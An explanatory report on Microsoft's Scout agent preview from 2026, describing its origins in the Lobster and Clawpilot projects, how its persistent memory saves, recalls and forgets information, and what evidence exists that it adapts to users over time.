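# Persistent memory and personalization in Microsoft Scout

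## What Microsoft Scout is and how it was released

Microsoft Scout is a personal AI agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks with tools such as email, files or a web browser, as well as answer questions. Microsoft announced Scout at its Build developer conference on 2 June 2026 and offered it only as an experimental preview, to organizations that had signed up for early access. Scout's memory saves preferences, decisions and context from one conversation for use in later ones.

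The fullest description of the Scout software that customers could install is Microsoft's documentation from June 2026. According to it, Scout reads and writes files on the user's computer, controls a browser, manages email, calendar and Teams chats, creates Office documents, and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Microsoft marked these pages as prerelease and subject to change, so the details may have changed since June.

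### An ordinary working day

Imagine a project manager who has installed Scout, on a Monday three weeks before a product launch.

At nine o'clock, an automation that the manager set up some time ago starts. An automation is a separate task that Scout runs on a schedule, such as Microsoft's example "Every Monday at 9 AM", or when a condition becomes true. This one gathers the past week's messages about the launch and turns them into a status report. To find those messages in the mailbox and chats, Scout queries Work IQ, Microsoft's service for finding and reasoning over a person's work data across Microsoft 365. Spataro (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, explained that such a service is needed because a model must pick out what matters for the task as well as have access to the data. To produce the report as a Word file, Scout follows a skill, a set of written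 instructions for one kind of task, stored in a file named SKILL.md. The app comes with skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and users can add their own.

The manager has also switched on heartbeat, a mode in which Scout automatically runs the same prompt at regular intervals. The user chooses an interval between fifteen minutes and two hours, selects the days and hours when heartbeat is active, and sets separate permissions for what Scout may do while the user is away. This manager has asked Scout to look for urgent mail and calendar clashes. At half past ten, Scout reports that a budget review overlaps with a supplier call.

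The manager asks Scout in the chat window to move the call. Scout drafts a message to the supplier but doesn't send it yet, because sending an email counts as a sensitive action. The app first shows the manager exactly what Scout is about to do. The manager can approve the message, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which approves it and lets future actions of the same pattern run without asking.

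In the afternoon, Scout does the kind of work that Microsoft advertised in its launch post of 2 June. It prepares material for the next meeting, blocks out calendar time ahead of a deadline and flags a stalled decision. For a larger job, such as researching three competing products, it can start sub-agents, which work in the background and return their results when they finish.

With a chatbot, the manager would have had to think of each of these requests, type it in, and then act on the answer. Workplace assistants have mostly worked this way, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots*, with each exchange ending once the tool answers the user. Microsoft makes the same distinction between Scout and its own Copilot Chat, a cloud service for drafting, summarizing and answering questions. Copilot Chat cannot open files on the user's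 computer, run shell commands or control a browser, and it has no mode for working on its own.

TestingCatalog's *Early look Microsoft rolls out Scout AI agent to Frontier users* describes a familiar chat window with a menu of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of Scout's background work starts from something the user wrote earlier, such as the heartbeat prompt, which someone has to write and schedule. In the app documented in June, "always-on" largely means that Scout repeats or follows up on instructions without a new request each time.

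### Lobster, Clawpilot and Project Lobster

Scout grew out of two projects that Microsoft employees began separately. Both drew on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent, which attracted much attention in early 2026. In *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot*, the technology blogger Quickenden (2026) writes that OpenClaw appeals to people because they can leave an agent running that retains context, uses tools and acts on their behalf, instead of opening an AI tool for each question and closing it again.

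Microsoft told the story of the two projects in its online publication, Command Line, through a conversation with the people who started them. Omar Shahine, a long-time employee, had seen OpenClaw demonstrations that struck him as little more than party tricks and wondered how useful such an agent could be. In his spare time he built one for his family and named it Lobster. It had its own Apple ID and email address, so he could text it from any device. Lobster handled travel logistics and sent the family reminders. Shahine first divided it into three agents, each with its own security profile and access to tools, and eight weeks in he had nine agents.

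He presented Lobster to an internal group called AI Accelerator, and then became corporate vice president of "Project Lobster", responsible for bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365 and the cloud.

Meanwhile, Jakob Werner, a member of Microsoft's technical staff, was building a desktop app inspired by OpenClaw. He wanted a personal assistant that anyone at Microsoft could use and that met the company's security requirements. Colleagues knew it as Clawpilot, and Microsoft says thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner joined the small team that Shahine began assembling. Employees elsewhere in the company contributed code. The team checked whether these contributions changed the product's central idea, and it turned down some of Shahine's own changes.

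The app that customers installed seems to descend from Werner's side of this family. The blogger behind A Guide to Cloud used the app months before Build, when it was still called Clawpilot, and reports that teams at Microsoft had earlier called it "the m repo". Traces of the "m" name remained in the installed software, including a skills folder called m-skills and a memory file called m-memory.json. Microsoft's documentation also lists the m-skills folder, which gives the blogger's account some support.

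### The announced agent and the installed app

Microsoft released Scout through Frontier, its early-access program for organizations. An organization takes part with its tenant, the separate area of Microsoft 365 that holds its users, data and policies. Frontier customers agree to preview terms, under which features may change or never reach general release.

The version those customers could install in June was narrower in scope than the agent Microsoft announced. In the launch post, Microsoft presented Scout as the first of a new category of always-on agents called Autopilots. It would work across cloud, desktop and web. People would talk to it in Teams, and the desktop app would play a supporting role by extending its reach to the browser and local files.

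In the June documentation, Scout is only a desktop app. It requires Windows 11 or macOS 12 or later, along with several licences and approvals, according to Microsoft's installation guide. The user signs in and types requests into the app's chat window. Scout has no mobile version because it needs the computer's files, shell and browser. If the app loses its connection to Microsoft's servers, work in progress pauses until it reconnects.

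The two descriptions also differ on whose identity Scout acts under. According to the launch post, every agent has its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, so that an organization can trace each action to a known actor. Microsoft repeated this in Command Line. According to the documentation, users sign in with their own Microsoft 365 credentials, and Scout can then access any services and data their account is allowed to use. The documentation's FAQ does not mention a separate account for the agent.

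The distinction matters to employers because an administrator can give an agent with its own account fewer rights than the person it works for, and can in principle tell from the records whether the agent or the person sent a message or opened a file. An app that signs in as the user starts with access to everything the user can open, so its limits have to come from the approval prompts, the permission settings and the rule that Scout stays inside one chosen folder on the computer unless the user grants more access.

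It is also unclear how much OpenClaw code the June app contained. Microsoft called Scout "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology" in the launch post, and in Command Line it described a runtime that treats the agent's container, the sealed-off environment where it runs, as untrusted and keeps credentials outside it. In the documentation's answers about the desktop app, Microsoft mentions neither OpenClaw nor such a container, but it does name the GitHub Copilot SDK, a software toolkit through which Scout may connect to outside AI models.

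Microsoft disclosed some of this near the end of the launch post, which said Frontier organizations would get an "early" desktop experience that its own employees had already been using. But the broader description of Scout spread more widely than this qualification. A notice to administrators, which the IT firm itelio reproduces in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes Scout both as an agent with its own identity, integrated across the Microsoft 365 apps, and as a preview for Windows and macOS. *Microsoft Puts Scout at the Center of Its Agentic AI Strategy* (2026), in the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner, instead describes Scout as a framework developers use to build and coordinate agents, which fits neither the launch post nor the app.

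Scout's two predecessors may explain the difference between the announced and installed versions. The announced Scout resembles Lobster, an agent with its own accounts that its owner messages from anywhere, while the installed one resembles Clawpilot.

### From the June preview to Autopilot

The main dates in 2026 are these:

- **2 June:** Microsoft announces Scout at Build and opens the desktop app to Frontier organizations and to a select group of customers in private preview.
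- **30 July:** This is the date on Microsoft's release note for a desktop update, covering versions 0.23.331 to 0.23.578, as copied in Releasebot's *Microsoft Scout Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Scout can now retrieve transcripts of Teams meetings, book meeting rooms, manage inbox rules and give other people access to files. Users can keep shared workspaces in OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft still calls the app early and experimental.
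- **25 September:** Microsoft announces a new Copilot app. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, lists its contents as Chat, Cowork, Code and the Office apps, plus Autopilot, an always-on agent with usage-based billing.
- **17 November:** Autopilot begins rolling out to Frontier customers, as Spataro announced during Microsoft's Ignite conference.

The meaning of "Autopilot" changed between June and September. In June it referred to a category of which Scout was the first member. Over the summer, The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race* relayed a report about an internal memo describing Microsoft's plan to merge its consumer and business Copilot apps and add "AutoPilot" agents for jobs such as scheduling and email summaries. By September, Autopilot was the name of one agent inside the new app. According to Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot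 Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, Microsoft planned to start its private preview at the end of that month.

Microsoft does not appear to have explained publicly what became of Scout. The claim that Autopilot is Scout renamed comes from a blog post published on the day of the September announcement. *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026) described Autopilot as "formerly known in preview state as 'Scout'". The post cites no Microsoft statement for this, and it opens by treating Scout as AI that runs on a local machine, whereas Autopilot mainly does not. Two weeks later, *Copilot vs Cowork vs Scout* (Anderson, 2026) still compared Scout with Microsoft's other tools and advised readers on which to use. That is weak evidence against a simple renaming, since a buyer's guide can lag behind a company's plans.

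Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (20 November 2026) does not mention Scout. It describes an agent that runs in the cloud, has its own identity and keeps working after the user switches off the laptop. Microsoft announced a similar agent in June under the name Scout, which may be why Quickenden took the two for one product. The desktop app that customers installed in June had a different design, so its documentation is not a guide to how Autopilot works.

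## How Scout saves, recalls and forgets

Suppose the project manager tells Scout "no meetings before ten" while rescheduling calls in the June desktop app. Three weeks later, in a new conversation, the manager asks Scout to find half an hour with a supplier. Scout will avoid nine o'clock only if it saved the remark, still has it, and passes it to the model, and the model acts on it. Microsoft has documented parts of this sequence.

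### From a remark to a saved memory

A language model works from the text the app sends it with each request. In the first conversation, that text includes the manager's remark, so Scout can follow the preference without saving anything. In its guidance for people who build agents, Microsoft calls this short-term memory because it covers only the current session.

When the manager opens a new conversation, the remark is no longer in the text the model receives. Scout can bring it back by using a saved memory, which is a short note it made from the conversation, or by searching session history, which is the record of the conversation itself. Microsoft lists these as separate capabilities in its responsible AI FAQ for Scout, although it keeps the data for both in the user's OneDrive.

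The manager does not have to ask Scout to remember anything. According to Microsoft's June user guide, Scout "proactively saves important information as you work", and these memories persist across sessions. The guide does not define "important" or specify whether Scout saves during or after the conversation, whether it notifies the user, or how closely the memories follow the user's words.

The wording of the saved note matters for a remark like this one. The manager may have meant a permanent rule, or only this week, because of a school run. A note that reads "User does not take meetings before 10:00" would leave out any one-week limit or exception for an important client, and it wouldn't specify which time zone applies when the manager travels.

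According to the blog A Guide to Cloud, which published screenshots of the app on 12 June 2026, each entry in the Memories panel has a category label, such as preference, fact, decision or context. The manager's remark would presumably be labelled a preference. The blogger thinks the labels also help Scout find the right memory, which is plausible, but Microsoft's user guide doesn't mention the labels.

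The same panel held only six memories, although the blogger had been running Scout for months. Scout may save few memories, or it or the blogger may have deleted earlier ones. Still, this one user's panel is a reason not to assume that Scout saves every passing preference.

### What the provenance tag records

Each memory also has a provenance tag that records where it came from: session-inferred, imported or external. Microsoft explains only the external tag in any detail, saying it is for material such as emails and web pages. "Session-inferred" presumably means that Scout drew the memory from a conversation with the user. "Imported" presumably means that the user loaded it from elsewhere, since the Memories panel has an import button.

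The manager's remark should therefore get the session-inferred tag. If Scout had instead found the preference in a colleague's email, it should get the external tag, and Scout would check with the manager before acting on it, to guard against planted instructions.

The tag identifies only the kind of source a memory came from. Microsoft mentions no date, link to the conversation or quotation. There is also no separate tag for things the user stated outright. After helping the manager decline several early meetings, Scout might conclude that the manager dislikes them, and that guess could carry the same tag as an explicit instruction. It is also unclear whether memories keep their original tags when someone exports them and loads them on another computer, or whether they all become "imported".

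GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, keeps a fuller record for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. It stores each user preference with citations, which may include the user's own words. The manager could see from such a quotation that "no meetings before ten" had been a remark about one week.

In a June 2026 post about protecting AI memory in Microsoft 365, Microsoft (2026) wrote that a service should establish the user's intent and the information's provenance before it saves anything. The post concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot rather than Scout. Scout's tags record provenance in outline but don't record the user's intent.

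### Recall in a later scheduling task

Three weeks later, the manager types, "Find half an hour with the supplier next week." According to the user guide, saved memories are "available in future conversations", but there is no published account of how Scout chooses which memories to give the model.

Scout could send every memory with every request, which is practical when there are only six, or it could search for relevant ones. The search method matters because the request and the memory share almost no words. A keyword search for "supplier" would miss a note about mornings, while a search by meaning might connect a request for a meeting with a preference about meetings.

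Related Microsoft products recall memories in different ways, so they don't settle how Scout does it. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) described a system that put the most recent memories about a code repository into the prompt at the start of each session, with search planned for later. Microsoft's documentation for its code editor, VS Code, describes an older system of local memory files that loads the first 200 lines of a user's notes.

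Suppose the preference does reach the model. Scout still has to apply it. The user guide lists what Scout does automatically when it schedules a meeting:

- it checks whether the attendees are available;
- it respects out-of-office blocks;
- it turns names into email addresses with the organization's directory;
- it asks about tentative or unaccepted events before offering those times.

Saved preferences are not on the list. They may influence the result, but only as text that the model weighs against everything else in the request. If the supplier is free only at nine, the model might offer nine. A manager who cannot meet before ten would be safer blocking the earlier hours in the calendar, where Scout's documented checks should find the block.

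Microsoft does not specify whether heartbeats and automations, which run in the background, can access saved memories, or whether "future conversations" covers only the chat window. The simplest precaution is to write any relevant preference into the automation's own prompt.

If Scout does propose nine o'clock, the manager can ask it to search session history for what they said about early meetings. Microsoft's examples include "What did I work on last week?" and a request to find the session where the user set up a piece of software. A search can return the original exchange, including the school run that a short memory may have left out. In all of Microsoft's examples the user asks first, so they don't show whether Scout searches old conversations on its own before it schedules something.

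A preference could disappear from Scout's saved memories but remain in the session history, in the transcript of the conversation where it began. The FAQ gives no retention period for saved memories or transcripts.

### OpenClaw's memory files

Microsoft describes Scout as powered by OpenClaw, so OpenClaw's documentation may fill in the missing details. Its *Memory overview* describes a system that anyone can inspect, in which the agent writes its memories to Markdown files, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The model retains only what the agent has saved to disk.

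Scout keeps different kinds of information in different files. The manager's preference would go into USER.md, written as an instruction such as "Schedule no meetings before 10:00." If the preference later changes, the agent should replace that line instead of adding a contradictory one. Lasting facts and decisions go into MEMORY.md, and each day's observations go into a separate dated file.

OpenClaw loads USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session. When the user starts over, it also loads the notes from today and yesterday, and the agent can search older ones. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the full file stays on disk but the model receives a shortened copy, so the user may see a memory in the file that is missing from the model's copy.

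Before OpenClaw summarizes a conversation that has outgrown the available space, it silently reminds the agent to save anything important. A background process called dreaming then reviews the accumulated notes and moves a note into MEMORY.md only if the agent has recalled it often enough and in response to sufficiently varied queries.

Neither Microsoft's documentation nor A Guide to Cloud's account shows that Scout keeps its memories this way. The nearest thing to evidence is a file name, m-memory.json, that the blogger found in the installed software. JSON is also text, but it stores information in labelled fields for programs to read. That would suit a list of entries with categories and tags, and suggests a different arrangement from OpenClaw's diary-like notes. OpenClaw's overview also mentions changes made in July 2026, so some of these features may be newer than Scout, which Microsoft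 released in June.

### Werner's design for forgetting

Jakob Werner wanted Clawpilot, his desktop app, to forget as well as remember. In the Command Line conversation that Microsoft published, he said he did not want "an infinite diary of things" and compared the design with his own memory, which loses things he never uses. He described layers of memory that gradually disappear without use, while other memories become more relevant the more they are used.

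This design makes sense because a model can take in only so much text at once, and old notes take up space that recent ones could use. Disuse is also easy to measure, since it doesn't require judging whether a memory is true or important.

It is unclear how much of this design reached customers. Werner spoke of it as something he had built, but the June user guide has no rule for fading or expiry. A Guide to Cloud instead shows a setting for the maximum number of memories, which was 200. The blogger writes that older entries "age out" at the cap, but had only six memories stored and so probably did not see this happen. A cap could also work differently from Werner's design, because it might make room for a new memory by removing an old one that the user relies on every day.

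Microsoft has published no formula for the fading either. The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let a memory's strength be

strength = exp(−t/T)

where t is the number of days since the last use and T sets how slowly the memory fades. A new memory starts with T = 30 days, and the app deletes it when its strength falls below 0.2. That happens when t = T × ln 5, or about 1.61 × T, so a memory that nobody uses lasts about 48 days. Each use resets the clock to zero and doubles T.

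| Number of uses | T, in days | Days until deletion after the last use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 48 |
| 1 | 60 | 97 |
| 2 | 120 | 193 |
| 3 | 240 | 386 |
| 5 | 960 | 1,545 |

If the manager states the preference and then takes seven weeks of leave, the memory will be gone when they return, unless Scout used it at least once before they left. A few weeks of ordinary scheduling would make the memory last for years, which seems about right for a stable habit.

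But it is hard to tell when a memory has been used. If Scout sent every memory to the language model with every request and counted that as use, no memory would ever fade, so Scout would have to detect which memories affected the outcome. That is difficult for a preference like "No meetings before ten", which works by ruling things out. If nobody suggests an early meeting for a month, the preference changes nothing and appears unused, although the manager holds it as firmly as before.

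OpenClaw has a kind of fading that avoids this problem by ignoring use. The code change *feat(memory): Add opt-in temporal decay for hybrid search scoring* lowers the search ranking of dated notes as they get older. With the default setting, a note's score halves every 30 days, so after 90 days it is an eighth of the original. In the formula above, that corresponds to a T of about 43 days. The feature is off by default, exempts MEMORY.md, and deletes nothing.

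GitHub documents a firmer rule for Copilot. GitHub deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may reset when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. Microsoft repeated the rule in its VS Code documentation in November 2026.

However often a Copilot memory is used, it does not appear to last more than 28 days after its most recent use. If a programmer has a preferred format for a report written on the first of each month, the preference would usually expire shortly before it was next needed, because most months have 30 or 31 days. Werner's design would probably avoid this problem.

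Scout's memories are in OneDrive, whereas Copilot Memory is a cloud service that people manage on GitHub, so the 28-day rule for deleting notes should not be assumed to apply to Scout. Scout does use the GitHub Copilot SDK, but Microsoft mentions that toolkit as a connection to AI models, not as a store for memories.

### A child's age and a yearly deadline

Omar Shahine, who led Project Lobster, gave an example of a memory problem that fading would not fix. He had told ChatGPT that his daughter was 17 and his son 13. A year later, the chatbot still had the same ages. It did not distinguish facts that change with time from those that stay the same, such as a name.

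Forgetting by disuse would make this worse if the family came up often. In the illustrative model, a memory used five times survives for another 1,545 days, a little over four years. By then the daughter would be at least 21, but the memory would still give her age as 17. Use shows that people need a piece of information, and they may need it just as much after it has stopped being true. Each mistaken answer would also count as a use of the memory and strengthen it.

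The agent can partly address outdated memories by including dates in its notes. "Daughter is 17" will be wrong within a year. "Daughter was 17 in June 2026" lets the agent recognize when the information is old, and a date of birth lets it work out the correct age whenever someone asks.

A yearly deadline has the opposite problem. Suppose the manager must submit a department budget every 15 October. Nobody mentions it for most of the year, so in the model an unused memory of the deadline disappears by early December. One use extends that to late January. The memory needs three uses to last until the following October, and even then it has only three weeks to spare.

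Those three uses could all happen in one busy afternoon. Whether the memory survives would then depend on how often the manager happened to discuss the budget, which has little to do with how much harm missing the deadline would cause. Different numbers would move the cut-off, but as long as Scout deletes unused memories, important ones that are rarely used will be at risk. The deadline belongs in a calendar or an automation. OpenClaw's documentation similarly recommends scheduled tasks for exact reminders and memory for background.

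### Expiry dates and rechecking

An expiry date would let Scout keep each of these memories for a period that suits its content. The daughter's age could expire on her next birthday. The budget deadline could stay until 16 October, even if it was rarely used, and "no meetings before ten this term" could expire when the term ends.

OpenClaw advises agents to record such conditions in the note itself when they affect what the agent should do later, including when an instruction applies, when it ends and who gave it. But OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy", so the agent still has to read the condition and obey it. Microsoft offers a stricter mechanism to developers who build their own agents through its Foundry Agent Service, which can give memories a default lifetime. Scout's June documentation describes nothing equivalent.

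Expiry dates help only when somebody knows in advance when a memory will stop being accurate. The manager's preference for late starts has no obvious end. Project dates are harder to handle, because they can change the day after Scout saves them.

It is better to look up changing facts again. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (October 2026) gives the example of an agent that works for an engineering lead. The lead likes summaries in the form "impact, owner, next action", and once mentioned that a project called Atlas was due on 15 December. The date in the official project system later changed to 18 November. An agent that saved both remarks would write a summary in the right format but with the wrong deadline. The article recommends remembering the format, fetching the date from the project system each time, and deleting the old copy.

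By November, Microsoft described Copilot using a similar division. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* uses "memory" for what Copilot has learned about the person and "context" for the current facts of the task. Scout's June documentation counts preferences, decisions and context all as memory. Preferences tend to last longest of the three, so a single rule for forgetting would work badly for some of them.

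GitHub has tested rechecking. Its system stores each fact about a code repository with citations to the lines of code that support it. One example is the rule that a version number must match in three files. Before an agent relies on the rule, it opens those files to check it. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the cited code supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent should save it again with a new date.

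To test this, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents caught the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. In a separate trial, developers merged 90 percent of the code changes Copilot proposed with memory on, compared with 83 percent without it.

The planted errors were fairly easy to expose, since a citation to a missing line fails as soon as the agent checks it. The trial with developers tested the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rechecking. Still, the results support rechecking facts that have an authoritative source. Scout could do this for many workplace facts, because it can already read the user's calendar, files and email.

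The manager's preference has no such source. GitHub acknowledges the same gap in Copilot. The agent checks citations for facts about code but uses its "best judgment" about whether personal preferences still apply. Only the manager can confirm whether they want meetings before ten. Asking before every meeting would defeat the purpose of remembering, but Scout could reasonably ask after the manager had accepted several nine o'clock invitations in a row. Microsoft's June documentation describes no such check for preferences saved from a conversation.

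## How Scout adapts to work habits, and whether it improves with use

Saved memories are only one reason Scout may come to fit a person's work. It also looks things up in their work data, follows skills and schedules they have written, and skips approval prompts they have told it to skip. Someone who finds Scout more helpful over time may be benefiting from any of these, or from a newer version of the software.

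### Where the fit comes from

The table describes the desktop app that Microsoft documented in June 2026.

| Source of the fit | Who makes the change | Does it persist? | Can the user read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Scout, as the person works | Yes, across conversations | Yes, in the Memories panel |
| Work data found through Work IQ | The user and colleagues, by writing emails, messages and files | As long as the user can open the source | The sources, yes; Microsoft documents no view of anything Work IQ infers from them |
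| Skills | The user, or Microsoft for the ones that come with the app | Until someone changes or deletes the file | The user's own skills, yes, as plain text |
| Heartbeat prompts and automations | The user | Until the user turns them off; a "one-shot" automation runs once | Yes, in their own panels |
| "Always allow" approvals | The user, from an approval prompt | Yes, for future actions of the same pattern | Shell command patterns, in the permission settings; unclear for other actions |

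None of these requires retraining the model. Scout doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. Memories, search results, skills and prompts change the text the model receives, while approvals change what the app lets it do without the user's confirmation. Microsoft says Scout does not use people's data to train AI models. *Enhancements to Microsoft Scout Increase AI Model, Chat Navigation Flexibility* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July users could switch models from one message to the next. Their memories and skills should carry over, because the app keeps them outside the model.

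Users can also rate a response with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft uses these ratings to evaluate and improve the product, but does not describe them as a way to personalize Scout for individual users.

Work IQ can make Scout seem to know the manager well on the first day. Scout connects directly to Microsoft 365 for simple requests, such as showing unread email, and queries Work IQ for questions that span several services. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks what John said about the product deadline "across all channels". Scout can answer this without any memory of John because the messages are already in the manager's account. The answers may become fuller as more messages arrive, but that would happen even if the manager didn't use Scout in the meantime.

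Microsoft made a larger claim in its launch post, writing that Scout "builds context powered by Work IQ" over time, learning how people work and what they care about. A Guide to Cloud writes that Scout uses Work IQ to learn who works with whom and which file people mean by "the Q3 deck". The June user guide covers only Work IQ queries, and Microsoft has not explained whether Work IQ also keeps a record of such patterns for Scout. Microsoft may also have used the name "Work IQ" for more than search. Its November post about Copilot counts memory and skills as parts of Work IQ, while Scout's June documentation treats them as separate features.

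Approvals are also a form of personalization. A user can allow a pattern of shell commands, such as Microsoft's example `python *.py`. The asterisk stands for any file name, so the pattern covers every Python script run with a matching command, including scripts written after the user allowed it. After a few such approvals, Scout interrupts less often and gets more done. It can then seem more capable, although it understands the work no better than before.

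Users can also name Scout and choose its personality. In the demonstration that TechCrunch journalist Russell Brandom saw, it was named "Sebastian". A Guide to Cloud lists seven personalities, including a sarcastic teenager. The chosen personality lasts across new chats and affects how Scout writes to users, but not what it knows about them.

### A weekly report becomes a routine

The manager's Monday status report could have developed over four weeks.

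In the first week, the manager types a request: "Write a status report on the launch from last week's messages and meetings." Scout gathers the material through Work IQ and drafts a report with one paragraph for each colleague. The manager wants it arranged by project, with decisions first, so Scout rewrites it.

In the second week, the manager makes the same request in a new conversation. If Scout saved the correction and uses it, the draft will have the right order. Otherwise, the manager will have to repeat the correction. The correction is the only thing in the example that Scout might learn without being asked.

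In the third week, the manager writes the procedure as a skill. Microsoft's user guide has a nearly identical sample task. The file starts with a description, "Generates a weekly status report from my recent activity." The instructions are to review the past week's sent emails, calendar events and completed tasks, and summarize them by project, highlighting decisions, blockers and next steps. The manager adds two rules: keep the report to one page, and leave out supplier prices. Scout will find the file automatically in later conversations. It loads a skill only when the task calls for it, according to Context Window's *Sixty days with Microsoft Scout* (2026), a blog post by Microsoft employee Oliver Shackley.

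In the fourth week, the manager creates an automation. The form has fields for a name, a prompt and a trigger. The manager writes a prompt telling Scout to follow the report skill and save a draft, and schedules the automation for every Monday at nine. Because automations have stricter permissions than conversations, the manager decides to check each draft and send it personally.

The report now appears without a request and in the form the manager likes, almost entirely because the manager chose its sources, order, length and time. Scout contributed at most one saved preference about the order, which the skill has since made unnecessary. Each report contains new information because Scout looks up the news every Monday.

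Suppose the manager decides in week ten that blockers should come first. Telling Scout in chat will change that day's draft and may also create a memory, but the skill will still contain the old order. Microsoft does not say whether Scout revises a skill after a correction, or which it follows when a memory and a skill conflict, so the safest course is to change the skill itself.

Skills saved in the folder `~/.copilot/skills/` are available only on the computer where they were saved, whereas those in `~/.copilot/m-skills/` sync to the user's other devices. Microsoft does not check skills that users write, and it warns that the results depend on how well the skills are written.

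A heartbeat prompt needs the same maintenance. Shackley describes each heartbeat as a "stateless" run of one instruction, so nothing carries over from the previous run. If the manager ignores the same calendar warning ten times, Scout may well repeat it unless the manager rewrites the prompt.

The July updates let users run automations on schedules such as "the last Friday of every month", according to the release notes copied by Releasebot. Smith reports that the updates also let users set how much reasoning and context each automation uses.

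### Two accounts of learning

In an interview with Brandom (2026) for *Microsoft launches Scout, an OpenClaw-inspired personal assistant*, Omar Shahine described personalization largely as something users do. He said that people have quirks in how they work and "are codifying those patterns into memories and skills", and that the agent then understands them better and gains more agency. He expected the real value to come from skills that users develop themselves.

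In Command Line, Microsoft described Scout as an AI helper that "learns your goals, adapts to your daily work patterns" and identifies problems before they surface.

The weekly report fits Shahine's description better. Scout can save a preference on its own, but the documented way to teach it a procedure is to write one. It can act more freely when the user approves a pattern or sets a schedule. Microsoft's description would fit if Scout noticed the manager asking for the same report three Mondays in a row and offered to write the skill, but the June documentation describes no such feature.

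Brandom compares this customization to the way consumer AI tools keep their users, who find it harder to leave the more work they put into training an assistant. Microsoft therefore has a commercial reason to encourage customization, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to Make People Addicted to Scout* reported on an internal document that set out a plan to do so. Long use is also poor evidence that Scout improves, because a person with twelve skills and four automations might stay only because setting them up again elsewhere would take a week.

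### What is known from actual use

According to its FAQ, Microsoft measures whether Scout carries out the requested action, such as creating a file or sending an email, and whether the output meets the user's intent. It also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and evaluates safety and compliance.

Microsoft has published no results for any of these measures. There appears to be no published customer trial of Scout, and no independent review that follows people through several weeks of use. In the launch post, Microsoft wrote that the early version used by its employees was taking on coordination and flagging risks earlier, but gave no figures.

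Even good scores on these measures would not show that Scout improves as it learns about a user. To show that, Microsoft would need to compare the same person's early and later results on similar tasks. Average ratings could also rise without any improvement if, for example, Scout makes poor slides and people stop asking it for them.

Shackley's post, published in June after he had used Scout for two months, is the closest thing to a long-term account. He works at Microsoft, so it is not an independent review. He writes that the context "compounds" because every interaction is another signal about how he works.

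Most of his examples do not clearly depend on anything Scout worked out about him over the two months. A heartbeat checks Teams and email every thirty minutes and alerts him only to urgent messages. An automation builds a dashboard of product news every Friday. For studying, he wrote skills that tell Scout how to quiz him and explain things, and he says they worked "right from the start". He also has Scout gather information scattered across many systems into one document, which is a search task.

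Shackley also writes that output quality depends almost directly on how well the user has set up Scout, including its memory, skills and preferences. That supports the view that Scout improves when users work on its setup. The setup doesn't help equally with every task. He estimates that Scout gets a PowerPoint presentation 60 percent of the way, while Copilot inside PowerPoint gets nearly 90 percent of the way on the first attempt.

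The blog A Guide to Cloud, whose writer had also used Scout for months, calls memory the layer that makes Scout more useful over time. But the writer's routine relies heavily on instructions: four automations, one of which checks the inbox five times a day, and a heartbeat switched on only during busy periods. The memory feature the writer uses most is searching for something they told Scout the week before. This becomes more useful as the history grows, but it is a narrower benefit than having an agent that adapts to someone's habits.

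Neither account can separate the effect of memory from the effect of product changes. Microsoft updated Scout repeatedly between June and the end of July, adding abilities and making newer Claude models easier to find. A better model could improve every report even if Scout remembered nothing about the manager.

### Memora and other tests of agent memory

Researchers have measured memory more carefully in other systems. Their results do not describe Scout, but they show what a well-designed memory can add.

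The most relevant work by Microsoft's own researchers is *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tries to solve a common problem with agent memory, where small separate facts lose their connections to one another and short summaries lose the details. Memora stores the details in full and files them under a short phrase describing their subject.

Microsoft's *Memora*, a blog post from June 2026, gives the example of two colleagues, Dave and Sarah, who agree on new dates for a prototype, a pilot and a first product. Memora keeps all three dates in one entry about the timeline of "Project Orion". It adds several shorter tags, such as one for the prototype schedule, so that different questions can lead to the same entry. When the dates change, Memora adds the new information to the existing entry. When answering a question, a model can search again with different words, follow the tags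 to related entries, or stop searching.

The researchers tested Memora on two sets of questions about long conversations. GPT-4.1-mini built the memories and wrote the answers, and another model judged whether the answers were correct. The main comparison was with GPT-4.1-mini given the entire conversation history.

On the first test, LoCoMo, Memora answered 86.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82.5 percent for the full history. Mem0, which stores separate facts, reached 65.3 percent. The difference was larger on LongMemEval, where each history is about 115,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word):

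| What the question tests | Full history | Memora |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Facts that have changed | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Other things the user said | 85.7% | 98.6% |
| Information from several conversations | 51.1% | 78.2% |
| Dates and the order of events | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Things the assistant said | 98.2% | 78.6% |
| **Average** | **65.6%** | **87.4%** |

Memora gave the model about 2,900 tokens per question, a small fraction of the full history. Xia and colleagues think it did better because the model had less irrelevant text to deal with. When given the full history, the model usually failed to use the preference it needed, even though the history contained every preference.

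The exception was the assistant's own statements, on which Memora did almost twenty percentage points worse than the full history. A similar weakness would matter in office work if the manager asked, "Which supplier did you recommend in March?" Scout's session history might help, because it records both sides of the conversation.

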